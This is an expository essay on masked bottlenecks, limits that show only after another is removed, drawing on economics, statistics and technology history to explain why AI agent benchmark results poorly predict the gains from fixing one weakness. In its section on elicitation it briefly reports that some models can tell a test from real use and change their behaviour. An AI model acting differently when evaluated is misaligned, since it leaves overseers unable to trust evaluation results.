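# Masked bottlenecks: limits that appear only after another limit is removed

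## What a masked bottleneck is

A masked bottleneck is a weakness in a system that has no visible effect because a tighter limit already holds performance down. It shows only when someone removes that limit. Factory managers and historians of technology have described versions of this for more than half a century. The same problem now comes up in artificial intelligence, where developers repair one weakness at a time and forecasters have to guess how much difference each repair will make.

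A workshop makes wooden brackets in three stages. The saw can cut 10 a day, the drill can drill 14 and the paint booth can paint 50. Every bracket passes through all three in that order, so the workshop finishes 10 a day. The owner then buys a saw that cuts 100 a day, ten times as many as before. Output rises by only 40 percent, to 14 a day, and 86 undrilled brackets pile up in front of the drill each day.

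The drill could handle 14 brackets a day before the new saw arrived, and it still can. But while only 10 a day reached it, a drill that could handle 1,000 would have given the same daily output. If the owner had replaced the drill first, output would have stayed at 10, and she might reasonably have decided that drilling didn't matter.

In this example the saw was the binding constraint, the limit that currently sets a system's performance. Only easing that limit improves the result. Economists use the phrase a little more loosely. In *Growth Diagnostics*, the framework that Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco published in 2008, governments of poor countries look for the obstacle that most holds back growth and work on that one. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, define the "most binding constraint" as the distortion whose removal is estimated to increase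 growth the most. That definition allows several obstacles to bind at once, some more than others, whereas in the workshop only one does.

The drill was the masked bottleneck because it meets three conditions: its weakness existed before the fix, had no visible effect at that time, and limits output now that the earlier limit is gone. The paint booth does not yet meet the third condition. It is too slow for the new saw, but the drill now hides this just as the old saw hid the drill's weakness, and the booth will limit output only when the owner improves drilling as well. A drill that spoiled one bracket in ten would not meet the second condition, because the workshop would have been losing a bracket a day even before the fix.

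"No visible effect" means no effect on the result that people are tracking. The drill's weakness didn't show in the output figures, but anyone who timed the drill could have seen that it ran for about 71 percent of the day, while a drill with a capacity of 1,000 would have run for 1 percent.

### Telling it apart from similar cases

Suppose the owner had once run a large batch through the drill and written down the figure 14. The drill is then a known next bottleneck, a limit that someone has measured or predicted before it binds. The machinery is the same, and so is the output after the new saw arrives. The only difference is that the owner knows about the drill's limit, so she can order a second drill along with the saw.

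A created bottleneck is a limit that the fix causes. Suppose the drill could handle 60 brackets a day, but the new saw leaves rough edges, and a rough bracket takes four times as long to drill. The drill's capacity falls to 15. Output rises from 10 to 15, which looks almost exactly like a masked bottleneck at 14 in the sales figures. But the remedy is different. The owner should change the saw blade, because a second drill would be expensive and the cuts would still be rough.

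Removing a constraint sometimes helps much more than this. Headroom is how far performance can rise after one constraint is removed before another binds. If the drill could handle 1,000 brackets a day, the new saw would have raised output from 10 to 50, the paint booth's limit. That is headroom of 40 brackets a day, against 4 with the actual drill. The two cases differ only in degree because there is always another limit. Even if no machine were slow, the number of customers would eventually limit output.

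The owner can tell from output after the fix whether the headroom was large, and from her notes from before the fix whether anyone knew about the drill. To tell a masked bottleneck from a created one, she can feed a stack of brackets cut on the old saw to the drill as fast as it will go. If the drill manages only 14 a day, the limit was already there before the fix. If it manages 60, the new saw created the bottleneck.

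| | Drill's limit on record before the fix? | Output after the fix | Drill tested on brackets from the old saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked bottleneck | No | 14 | 14 |
| Known next bottleneck | Yes | 14 | 14 |
| Created bottleneck | Either way | 15 | 60 |
| Large headroom | Either way | 50 | 1,000 |

Output may also not change at all, which is harder to interpret. The saw may never have been the binding constraint. The saw and drill may both have been limited to 10, in which case improving either one alone does not raise output. Or the new saw may never have run at its advertised speed, so the saw's capacity did not increase.

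Santos and Hani describe a puzzle of this kind in national economies. Average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010, but on average incomes did not rise to match. In Ghana, schooling expanded greatly while income per head stagnated. One explanation is that other constraints were binding and kept employers from using the new skills. Another is that the schools taught so little that skills hardly increased. In six of ten countries surveyed, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences without help. We cannot tell from income figures alone which explanation is right.

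### Where the idea comes from

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg wanted to know why inventors pick one problem over another. He reasoned that the desire for lower costs is too general to explain the choice, since every firm has it. In *The Direction of Technological Change*, Rosenberg (1969) proposed that engineers start from the plant they already have and "attack the most restrictive constraint". When they succeed, other parts of the plant cannot keep up, so they work on those next. For instance, bicycle makers in the 1890s found a faster tool for shaping the outside of a wheel hub, but could not get its full benefit until they had a faster drill for the inside. Rosenberg called such chains "compulsive sequences".

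Rosenberg's account also helps explain why weaknesses stay masked. Engineers who focus on whatever limits them most today have little reason to examine a component that is keeping up. He also observed that inventors often improve one part far more than is needed to correct an imbalance, which leaves some other part lagging. He conceded at the outset that "historical examples by themselves prove nothing". Because he chose episodes in which the next problem was obvious and somebody solved it, they show that these sequences happen, but not how often fixing one limit immediately exposes another.

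Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, called the lagging part a "reverse salient" in *Networks of Power* (1983), his history of electrification. The magazine strategy+business explains that the term comes from warfare, where it means a section of an advancing force that has fallen behind the rest of the front and holds up the whole army. A part of a system can fall behind without getting worse if the parts around it improve. The blog Rough Type adds that a new reverse salient forms as engineers overcome the old one, often where they thought they had solved the problem years before.

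Hughes's term covers both masked and created bottlenecks, and real cases can be hard to sort. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, gave the example of the ship's magnetic compass. Shipbuilders had introduced iron hulls and electric motors as improvements, but these surrounded the compass with stray fields that caused errors in heading. The errors began to matter when guns gained longer range, because a small error in heading then meant a wide miss. Hughes concluded more generally that deliberate changes to some components often lead to unintended malfunctions in others.

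A reverse salient also differs from a bottleneck in the ordinary sense. Dedehayir (2009) pointed out in *Bibliometric study of the reverse salient concept* that a bottleneck may need no attention while people are satisfied with what the system produces, and becomes a reverse salient when they ask for more. The workshop's drill, for example, is adequate while customers want 14 brackets a day but becomes a reverse salient when they want 40. Dedehayir also noted that Hughes, unlike Rosenberg, counted organisations and other social arrangements among the parts that can lag.

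Eliyahu Goldratt turned the same observation into a routine for managers. His theory of constraints reached most readers through *The Goal*, a novel he wrote with Jeff Cox about a failing factory, first published in 1984. According to Pforsich's *Sample Key Points from The Goal*, the book defines a bottleneck as a resource that can handle no more than the work that arrives at it. By that definition, the workshop's drill became a bottleneck when the number of brackets reaching it rose from 10 to 100.

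Pretorius describes Goldratt's procedure in *Introducing in-between decision points to TOC's five focusing steps*. Managers find the constraint and get as much as they can from it as it stands. They then run everything else at the pace the constraint can absorb, and pay for more capacity only after that. Once they have broken the constraint, they start again, because something else has become the constraint. Goldratt also warned about inertia, meaning that people keep following rules that made sense only for the old constraint. In the workshop, one such rule might be that the saw must run through lunch.

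*The Goal* also contains a created bottleneck. The managers in the story tag the parts that their bottleneck machines need, so that workers will handle those parts first. Staff soon report new bottlenecks elsewhere in the plant. LitCharts' *The Goal* explains that machinists now spend most of their time on tagged parts and neglect the others. ACCA, the accountancy body, mainly blames overproduction, because machines with spare capacity were clogging the plant with more parts than the bottlenecks could absorb. On either explanation, adding machinery would have been the wrong response. ACCA distinguishes this episode from cases where managers really do raise a bottleneck's capacity and another machine, or eventually the size of the market, becomes the limit.

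Critics cited by Pretorius object that little in the theory is new and that it can lead managers to dwell on some issues and ignore others. A more specific problem for masked bottlenecks is that managers following the original steps look for the next constraint only after they have broken the present one. Pretorius's revised version has them ask whether a constraint is "about to be broken" and, if so, add capacity to the parts that are due to become constraints. That is sensible when the next bottleneck is known, but it doesn't help a manager who has never learned the drill's true capacity.

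### The terms needed for AI

Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, applied Hughes's term to AI in December 2025. In *The Shape of AI*, published in One Useful Thing, he argued that a single weakness can make a system look incapable of a whole kind of work, and that when a lab fixes it "the entire system can jump forward". His main example was slide decks. AI had been able to write their content for over a year but could produce good decks only once a better image generator arrived, so the headroom was large. The essay also describes a case where the next bottleneck is already known. If AI finds promising drugs ten times faster, clinical trials will still take just as long. Mollick chose slide decks because AI had just become much better at making them, so the example can't show how common such jumps are.

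The AI discussed here is mostly built on language models. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or the means to run code, that works through many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. In 2025, an agent placed in the top 5 percent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the report carried by AAP.

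Researchers measure these systems mainly with benchmarks and capability evaluations. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare models. A capability evaluation is a broader inquiry into what a model can do, and it may use benchmarks along with other tests. Developers and governments often run these evaluations to check for dangerous abilities. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists them among the risk management practices that the same safety report recommends.

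The result depends heavily on elicitation, which is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. Testers may reword the instructions, supply better tools, allow more computation or train the model a little further on similar tasks. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the model can do and what it did in the evaluation. The model can also add to this gap. AAP reports that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

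An agent's task is a chain of steps, like the workshop's. To repair a fault in a program, the agent has to find the right file, work out the cause, write a correction and check that it works. If a broken search tool stops it from finding the file, the benchmark records the same failure whether the agent would have written an excellent correction or a useless one. After the testers repair the tool, the score may rise sharply, or it may barely change because the agent is bad at writing corrections.

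## What theory predicts when one limit is removed

In the bracket workshop, a saw ten times as fast raised output by only 40 percent because the three machines run at once, each on a different bracket, so the slowest one limits output. If one carpenter instead saws, drills and paints each bracket before she starts the next, the time at all three machines adds up. A bracket takes her a tenth of a day at the saw, a fourteenth at the drill and a fiftieth in the paint booth, so she finishes 5.2 a day. With the new saw she finishes 9.9, a gain of 89 percent. The drill was not a masked bottleneck for her, because one that could handle 1,000 brackets a day would have raised her output from 5.2 to 8.3 even with the old saw.

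So the gain from a fix depends on how the parts of a system combine, and so does how well the next weakness hides.

### When the steps take turns

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that extra processors would speed up programs less than people hoped, because some of the work cannot be split among them. Programmers now call this Amdahl's law, and it also applies to the carpenter example.

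Call the original running time 1, and let f be the fraction of that time that a fix can speed up. The rest still takes 1 − f. If the fix makes its part s times faster, that part now takes f/s. The new running time is the sum of the two, and the speedup is the old time divided by the new one:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a program spends 90 percent of its time searching and 10 percent writing results to disk, making the search ten times faster reduces the running time to 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original, a speedup of 5.3. Writing to disk takes as long as before, but its share of the running time rises from 10 percent to 0.1/0.19, or 53 percent. Making the search 100 times faster would give a speedup of 9.2. Faster searching alone cannot raise the speedup above 1/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of the original time spent searching, so the limit here is 10.

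Speeding up the disk also helps more after the fix. Before it, halving the disk time would have made the program 5 percent faster. Afterwards, it cuts the running time from 0.19 to 0.14, which makes the program 36 percent faster. A programmer could have predicted all of this by timing the program, so the disk is a known next bottleneck once someone has timed it. The prediction assumes that the search and the disk never work at the same time, and that the faster search doesn't change the disk's job. If the faster search produced messier results that took longer to write, the fix would have created part of the bottleneck.

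### When one input can partly replace another

Economists have a more general formula that covers both the workshop and the carpenter. Suppose that finished software needs two inputs, C for code and R for review, with equal weight:

output = (½·C^ρ + ½·R^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is near zero, extra of one input hardly helps with a shortage of another. Economists call this a constant-elasticity production function because σ stays the same however much of each input there is. Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, notes that statisticians call the formula a power mean. With ρ = 1 it is the ordinary average. As ρ falls, the smallest input gets more weight, until in the limit output equals the smallest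 input. The workshop example is that limit, and the carpenter example is the case ρ = −1, or σ = 0.5. If the carpenter's weights are f and 1 − f instead of one half each, the formula becomes Amdahl's law.

Suppose C and R both start at 1, so output is 1, and the amount of code then rises tenfold while review stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Output with ten times the code | Output with unlimited code |
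|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.16 | No limit |

If code and review are strict complements, a tenfold increase in code adds no output, because review was already holding output at 1. At an elasticity of 0.25, ρ is −3 and 10^(−3) is 0.001, so code contributes almost nothing to the sum. Output rises to 0.5005^(−1/3), or 1.2595, and infinite code would raise it only to 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.2599. Doubling the code would have raised output by 21 percent, which is most of the possible gain. At an elasticity of 1, the tenfold increase multiplies output by the square root of ten, and output has no upper limit as code grows.

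The formula can also measure masking. Suppose review starts out twice as plentiful as code. With strict complements (an elasticity of zero), improving review by 10 percent has no effect on output at first, but raises it by 10 percent once code has grown tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.25, the same improvement raises output by 0.9 percent before code grows and 9.9 percent after. With an elasticity of 1, it raises output by 4.9 percent in both cases. A weakness is therefore completely masked only when the elasticity is zero, but few organisations could distinguish a 0.9 percent change from ordinary month-to-month variation.

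Real production usually has more than two inputs, and they often join one after another. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) apply the formula in layers. Lines of code combine with human effort to make files, files combine with more effort to make larger changes, and so on up to a released program. If only the bottom layer improves and human effort stays fixed, part of the gain disappears at each layer. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.25, the value they estimated from the work of software developers, a tenfold increase at the bottom raises output by 26 percent one layer up, 10 percent at the next and less than 5 percent at the one after that. A modest tool near the end of the process can therefore raise final output more than a much more powerful one at the beginning.

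### Weak links in a whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same formula to the American economy. A weak link is a necessary step whose poor performance limits the whole, however good the other steps are. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some set of tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output grows by a factor of

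(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by 2 percent if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 0.7 percent if it is 0.25. Jones and Tonetti use a share of one third for all the work that a person could do remotely at a computer. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, the formula gives a gain of about 19 percent (18 in their draft). Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports 19 percent from a related essay by Jones but applies it to half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives 35 percent for that share at the same elasticity.

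The largest gains come from fixing the last weak links. At the same elasticity, perfecting tasks worth 90 percent of GDP multiplies output by 2.7, tasks worth 95 percent by 3.6, and tasks worth 99 percent by 7.2. The limit disappears when no weak link remains. Extrapolating from the early repairs would therefore badly underestimate the gains from later ones.

These results depend heavily on the elasticity. For the same third of GDP, the gain is 14 percent at an elasticity of 0.25, 50 percent at 0.5 and 238 percent at 0.75. Jones and Tonetti base their choice of 0.3 on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7 in the studies they cite. They argue that these estimates are upper bounds because they include firms moving tasks from people to machines, which the model counts separately. They also note that the share of business income going to computers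 and other information technology fell from a peak of about 4.3 percent around 2000 to about 3 percent now, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, one would expect its share to have risen.

The assumption that nothing else changes is harder to defend. In the example of code and review, if one worker supplies each and code becomes free, the programmer has nothing to do. If she is as good at reviewing as her colleague, she can join him, which doubles the amount of review and raises output to 2.5 times its old level instead of 1.26. Real programmers would not all be equally good reviewers, and retraining takes time, so the actual increase probably lies between these figures. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that developers would shift their effort, but leave this out because the full problem has no simple solution. In his 2010 work on poor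 countries, Jones found that complementarity often mattered less than one might expect, because firms find ways to substitute.

Some historical evidence supports weak links, but it is weaker than it looks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth since 1950 if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks. On this account, the tasks that people still did by hand soon limited the gains from better machines, and growth continued because machines took over more of those tasks. But Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported, the minimum speed at which machines outpaced people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and little of the result remains.

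Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses radiologists to show the same mechanism inside a single job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, since machines would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. They also do other work, and when a machine takes over one part of a job, the remaining parts can become more valuable. Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI, because a product needs every link in its chain, and may bring some dangers forward, because an attacker has to break only one link.

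### Chains of steps that can fail

The inputs so far have been quantities, such as brackets or lines of code, but each step an AI agent takes either works or fails. The standard model for this comes from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993). The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the rubber O-rings, malfunction.

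In Kremer's model, a product needs n tasks. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's full value that she preserves on average, so a q of 0.95 might mean she has a 5 percent chance of ruining it. Workers make mistakes independently, and expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. Ten workers with a skill of 0.95 preserve about 60 percent of the value, while ten with a skill of 0.99 preserve about 90 percent. Adding workers doesn't help, because two mediocre workers can't replace one good one.

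The gain from improving one task is therefore proportional to the product of all the other skills. A firm with excellent people in every other post will pay the most for an excellent person in the last one. Kremer used this to explain why skilled workers cluster in the same firms, and why small differences in skill could lead to large differences in income between countries.

Suppose an agent that repairs faulty programs finds the right file in 5 percent of its runs. When it has the file, it writes a working correction 60 percent of the time, and a working correction passes the final check 90 percent of the time. The agent therefore succeeds in 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 2.7 percent of runs. If its developers raise the rate for finding the file to 95 percent, overall success rises to about 51 percent.

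Suppose the developers work on corrections first and raise that rate from 60 to 90 percent. Overall success rises from 2.7 to 4.1 percent. If they had already repaired the search, the same improvement would have raised it from 51 to 77 percent. Success rises by half in both cases. But without that repair, the developers would see about four successes in 100 runs instead of about three, and they would reasonably put the difference down to luck. To detect the improvement by the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent false alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of noticing a real effect), they would need about 2,800 runs of each version before repairing the search, and about 50 afterwards.

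This masking differs from the workshop's. Jones describes Kremer's model as the extreme case of strict complements, which is right for any single run, because one failed step makes the whole run fail. Over many independent runs, however, the average success rate is the product of the steps' chances of success. The quality of the corrections affects that average, but too little to notice.

In one version of Kremer's model, somebody inspects the work between stages. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of the figure, and Rembrandt would paint the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. The best workers go to the last stages because a mistake there ruins more accumulated work. The work that must come first also makes late stages expensive to observe. To watch their agent write one correction, developers must pay for an average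 of twenty attempts at finding the file.

People can also choose where to put the inspections. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can hand several consecutive steps to an AI as one chain. A human checks only the final output, and if it is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain. The chain works only if every step works, so its success rate is again the product of the steps' success rates. The expected time is the time for one attempt, including the check, divided by the chain's success rate.

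Suppose an analyst needs data and then a report. Fetching the data by hand takes her 30 minutes. An AI can draft the report. Each attempt takes her 10 minutes of instructions and checking and succeeds 80 percent of the time, so the report takes 12.5 minutes on average and the whole job takes 42.5. She could also ask the AI to fetch the data and write the report in one request. If it fetches the right data 20 percent of the time, this takes 62.5 minutes on average, so fetching the data herself is faster. Having the AI do both becomes faster once it gets the data right more than 29.4 percent of the time. At 90 percent, the whole job takes about 14 minutes on average.

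Improving fetching from 5 to 29 percent would thus save the analyst no time. Beyond that point, her job changes abruptly from fetching and checking to checking alone, and every further improvement saves her time. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better AI may have little effect for a while and then trigger a sudden reorganisation. Once the steps are chained, the analyst also no longer looks at the data, so when she gets a bad report, she cannot tell from the report alone whether the data or the drafting was at fault.

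Parts of the model have been tested on data about occupations. The steps that people give to AI tend to be adjacent in the workflow, and in jobs where the suitable steps are scattered, people use AI for fewer of them. Both findings fit the model, but an AI model generated the order of steps in each occupation, so the evidence depends on that order being accurate.

### Why past results do not show the next limit

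If developers know how the steps combine and how good each one is, they can calculate what any repair will gain. But they usually have to learn how good each step is from results that the binding constraint has already affected.

In the workshop, even a long sales record would not have revealed the drill's capacity. If the old saw had improved over the years from 6 brackets a day to 8 and then to 10, output would have risen with it, whatever that capacity was.

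A few of the program-repairing agent's runs get past the search, so they provide some evidence of how well it writes corrections. Exposure here means reaching the point in a task where the ability under study can first be used. Out of 100 runs, about five have exposure to writing a correction, though by chance the number could easily be anywhere from one to ten. If three of those five produce a working correction, the best estimate of the true success rate is 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 95 percent.

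So the developers know very little about what will happen when they repair the search. If they raise its success rate to 95 percent and the final check still passes 90 percent of working corrections, overall success could be anywhere from 13 to 81 percent. They know even less about the final check. Only about three runs reach it, and even if all three pass, its true pass rate could be as low as 29 percent.

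More runs help, but slowly:

| Total runs | Runs that find the file | Working corrections | Range for the true correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 15–95% |
| 400 | 20 | 12 | 36–81% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 60 | 50–70% |
| 8,000 | 400 | 240 | 55–65% |

The developers need roughly 3.84 × p(1 − p) / (r × d²) runs, where p is the rate they want to estimate, r is the share of runs with exposure, and d is the margin of error they can accept. For a correction rate of 60 percent, exposure in 5 percent of runs, and a margin of ten points, that is about 1,840 runs. Halving the margin quadruples the number. If the agent found the file only 1 percent of the time, the developers would need five times as many runs, and a benchmark with a few hundred tasks would give them almost no information about corrections.

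Even 8,000 runs might mislead the developers, because the runs that find the file may not be typical. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tasks are easy and 900 are hard. The agent finds the file in 40 of the easy tasks and 10 of the hard ones, which is 5 percent overall. It then writes a working correction for 28 of those 40 easy tasks and 2 of those 10 hard ones, which is 30 out of 50, or 60 percent, as before. If the developers repair the search so that the agent always finds the file, it corrects 70 percent of all the easy tasks and 20 percent of all the hard ones. That is 250 out of 1,000, so the true rate is 25 percent.

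More runs of the same kind would only make the developers more confident in the wrong number. If they had recorded which tasks were easy, they could have adjusted for the mix, although their figure for hard tasks would come from only ten runs. But often nobody knows which features of a task make it hard for a model. The bias can also go the other way. An agent that finds the file only after a long search may have little time or memory left to write a good correction, so a faster search would improve both steps.

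### What no amount of such data can settle

Statisticians studied this problem long before AI, in work on competing risks. A patient can die of heart disease or of cancer, and whichever kills first prevents the other. The problem is to predict what would happen to the survivors if doctors cured heart disease.

A factory owns many identical pumps, each with a belt and a motor, and scraps a pump as soon as either part fails. Let T₁ be the time at which the belt would fail and T₂ the time at which the motor would fail. For each pump, the factory can record only the earlier time, T = min(T₁, T₂), and which part failed, J. Suppose the belt failed first in 90 percent of the pumps. The motors in those pumps might have run for another ten years, or they might all have burned out within a week. The records would be the same in both cases, so the factory cannot use them to work out how much longer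 its pumps would last with unbreakable belts.

The factory's engineer might hope to get around this by assuming that belts and motors fail independently, and then checking the assumption against the records. The statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved in 1975 that this check is impossible. However many pumps the factory scraps, its records can establish only two functions:

Q₁(t) = P(T > t, J = 1) and Q₂(t) = P(T > t, J = 2)

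Q₁ and Q₂ are the chances that a pump lasts beyond time t and then fails through its belt or its motor. For any joint distribution of T₁ and T₂, however dependent they are, there is another pair of failure times, T₁\* and T₂\*, that are independent of each other and produce exactly the same Q₁ and Q₂. This holds provided the distributions are smooth and the two parts never fail at the same instant.

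The construction is short. Let hⱼ(u) be the rate at which pumps still running at time u fail through part j, which the engineer can calculate from the records. Then set

P(Tⱼ\* > t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ hⱼ(u) du)

and let the two times be independent. Pumps built this way fail at the same times and from the same causes as the real ones. So the data always fit independence, even when it is false. If pumps with weak belts also tend to have weak motors, perhaps because they stand in the hottest part of the factory, an engineer who assumes independence will expect unbreakable belts to help more than they do.

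The theorem applies most directly to agents on long jobs. An agent might stop because it runs out of memory or because it makes a mistake it cannot recover from, whichever happens first. Even with a log of how thousands of runs ended, developers cannot tell how long the agent would keep going with unlimited memory unless they assume something about how the two kinds of failure are related.

Simple counting gives a similar result for the program-repairing agent, whose steps always come in the same order. Out of 1,000 runs, 950 never found the file, and the agent wrote a working correction in 30 of the other 50. If the search were repaired perfectly, the agent might write a working correction in all of those 950 runs or in none, so the correction rate could be anywhere from 3 to 98 percent. The estimate of 60 percent depends on assuming that the 950 runs would have succeeded at the same rate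 as the other 50.

The developers can replace that assumption with evidence by picking tasks at random, giving the agent the right file and seeing whether it writes a working correction. Every run then tests this ability, so about 93 runs give the ten-point margin that required 1,840 before. Because the tasks are a random sample, they have the right mix of easy and hard ones, and the estimate in the example above would be near 25 percent. The factory could do the same by replacing each belt as it breaks and letting the motors keep running.

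The result of an intervention applies only to conditions like the ones it sets up. For example, an agent that is given the file has more memory left because it has not spent an hour searching for it, but it has also learned less about the program.

Testing each part separately also helps, and often takes less work. It shows how often each step succeeds, but those rates alone don't show how the failures overlap. Suppose an agent can find the file in 60 percent of tasks and, when handed the file, can write a correction in 60 percent of tasks. If the two abilities are independent, it will complete 36 percent of tasks. If it succeeds at both steps on the same tasks, it will complete 60 percent, and if its failures overlap as little as possible, only 20 percent. To find out how the failures overlap, the developers have to test both abilities on the same tasks.

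## Case histories from AI and other technologies

Developers can look for an AI agent's next limit by giving it the right file and seeing what it does. With most technologies, people fix the limit they can see and only then learn whether another soon takes its place. Five well-known cases, from cotton spinning to AI data centres, differ widely in how visible the next limit was beforehand. Of these, only the training of deep networks comes close to a pure masked bottleneck.

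### Cotton: the shuttle, the jenny and the loom

John Kay patented the flying shuttle in 1733. According to the usual account, weavers then began to use up yarn faster than women at spinning wheels could make it, and inventors responded with spinning machines. These made so much yarn that weaving became the slow step, and inventors turned to the loom.

The first half of the story does not fit the dates. Lancashire's cotton weavers hardly used the flying shuttle before James Hargreaves built his spinning jenny in the mid-1760s. The shuttle was of little use to them anyway, because most of their cloth was less than a yard and a quarter wide.

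There was a real shortage of yarn, but it had other causes and mainly affected one branch of the trade. Hargreaves lived near Blackburn, where weavers made a plain cloth for London's printers, half cotton and half linen. From about 1750, manufacturers had been giving these weavers raw cotton and leaving them to get it spun. Yorkshire's wool manufacturers were hiring spinners in the same villages, and the price of raw cotton had also risen steeply. The first jenny had eight spindles, and a wooden clasp replaced the spinner's trained fingers, so a weaver's children could operate the machine.

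Makers of checked cloth faced the same cotton prices, but they could use more linen yarn, which cost about half as much per pound. The Blackburn weavers could not do this with cloth for printing, because linen took dye badly and the pattern would have come out speckled. In the production formula, the elasticity of substitution between cotton and linen was high for checks and close to zero for printing cloth. The cotton shortage therefore held back printing cloth much more than checks.

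When the jenny reached France in 1771, it did expose a weakness in how many spinners there prepared cotton. The machine needed long-fibred cotton that workers had carefully combed and spun into a loose rope. Lancashire already prepared its cotton this way, but many French spinners used short, brittle fibre from the eastern Mediterranean and skipped the loose rope. For coarse cloth, preparing the cotton properly cost more than the jenny saved. Of forty jennies that went to spinners at Noyon in the 1780s, only six were still in use by 1789. The weakness had been only partly masked, since French yarn was already uneven, but it mattered far more once there was a machine that could not spin poorly prepared cotton well.

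The second half of the usual story, that faster spinning led to the power loom, has better support. World History Encyclopedia's *The Textile Industry in the British Industrial Revolution* dates three spinning machines, the jenny (1764), Richard Arkwright's water frame (1769) and Samuel Crompton's mule (1779), before Edmund Cartwright's power loom (1785). Cartwright, a clergyman, talked with some Manchester men in the summer of 1784. In an account from 1858 that Today in Science History reproduces, one of them predicted that once Arkwright's patent expired, mills would spin more cotton than anyone could find hands to weave. In another version, the worry was that the extra yarn would go abroad to cheaper weavers. Both versions date from decades after the event, but in both, people in the trade expected weaving to fall behind, which makes it a known next bottleneck.

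Knowing about the bottleneck did not lead to a quick solution. Cartwright first tried to copy what had worked in spinning, with a machine to weave several cloths at once, but it failed. He then set up a mill with twenty improved looms. According to EBSCO's *Patenting of the Steam-Powered Loom*, they wove about four times as fast as a skilled hand weaver, but this did not save enough labour to cover the setup cost, and the mill closed in 1793. Commercially viable power looms began to appear around 1803, but power looms could not weave the full range of Lancashire cottons until about 1860, some 75 years after the conversation with the Manchester men.

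### Processors and memory

Computer designers in the 1990s could see their next limit, the speed of main memory, much more clearly because they could measure it. A processor fetches data from main memory, which is large and slow. To avoid waiting, it keeps copies of recently used data in a cache, a small memory that runs at the processor's speed. Processors were getting faster every year, while main memory was barely improving.

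Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, asked when the gap would start to matter. If p is the chance that the cache holds the data, t_c the time to read the cache and t_m the time to read main memory, then

average access time = p·t_c + (1 − p)·t_m

They assumed that processors would get 80 percent faster each year and main memory 7 percent faster, so the ratio of processor speed to memory speed would grow by 68 percent a year. They started with a main memory that took four times as long to access as the cache, and a cache that lacked the requested data 1 percent of the time. The first three columns below follow from those assumptions, with time in processor cycles.

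| Year | Average access time | Time due to main memory | Main memory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.03 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 2000 | 1.52 | 0.53 | 35% |
| 2005 | 8.25 | 7.26 | 88% |
| 2010 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 99% |

On these figures, infinitely fast main memory would have shortened the average access by only 4 percent in 1995. The weakness of slow memory was almost fully masked, although everyone in the field knew the two growth rates.

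About one instruction in five uses memory, so once the average memory access takes longer than five instructions, the processor spends its time waiting, and speeding it up achieves nothing. Wulf and McKee call this point the "wall", and their assumptions put it about nine years away. Cutting the cache miss rate from 1 percent to 0.2 percent would delay the wall by only about three years, because the gap between processor and memory speeds grows fivefold in that time. Slower processor improvement would delay it longer. If processors improved by 50 percent a year instead of 80, the wall would be almost fourteen years away.

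John Ousterhout had also warned in 1989 that memory bandwidth, the amount of data memory can deliver per second, was likely to limit future machines (quoted in slides by McKee, 2003). In 1996, the chip designer Richard Sites said that most chips could already run code faster than memory could supply it (quoted in Kruger, 2008). In the main calculation, which assumed a nearly perfect cache, the wall came about eight years later.

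The date was always the weak part of the forecast. Wulf and McKee wrote that their prediction was "probably wrong too", since thirty years of similar forecasts had failed because of unstated assumptions. TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy* identifies one such assumption in their paper, that the cache's miss rate (the share of requests it cannot serve) stays fixed. A perfect cache misses only the first time a program uses a piece of data, so the miss rate falls when a program does more work on the same data. Engineers also improved how memory chips are organised, found better arrangements of caches, and attempted to put main memory on the processor chip itself, as reviewed in *Approaches to Addressing the Memory Wall* (2002).

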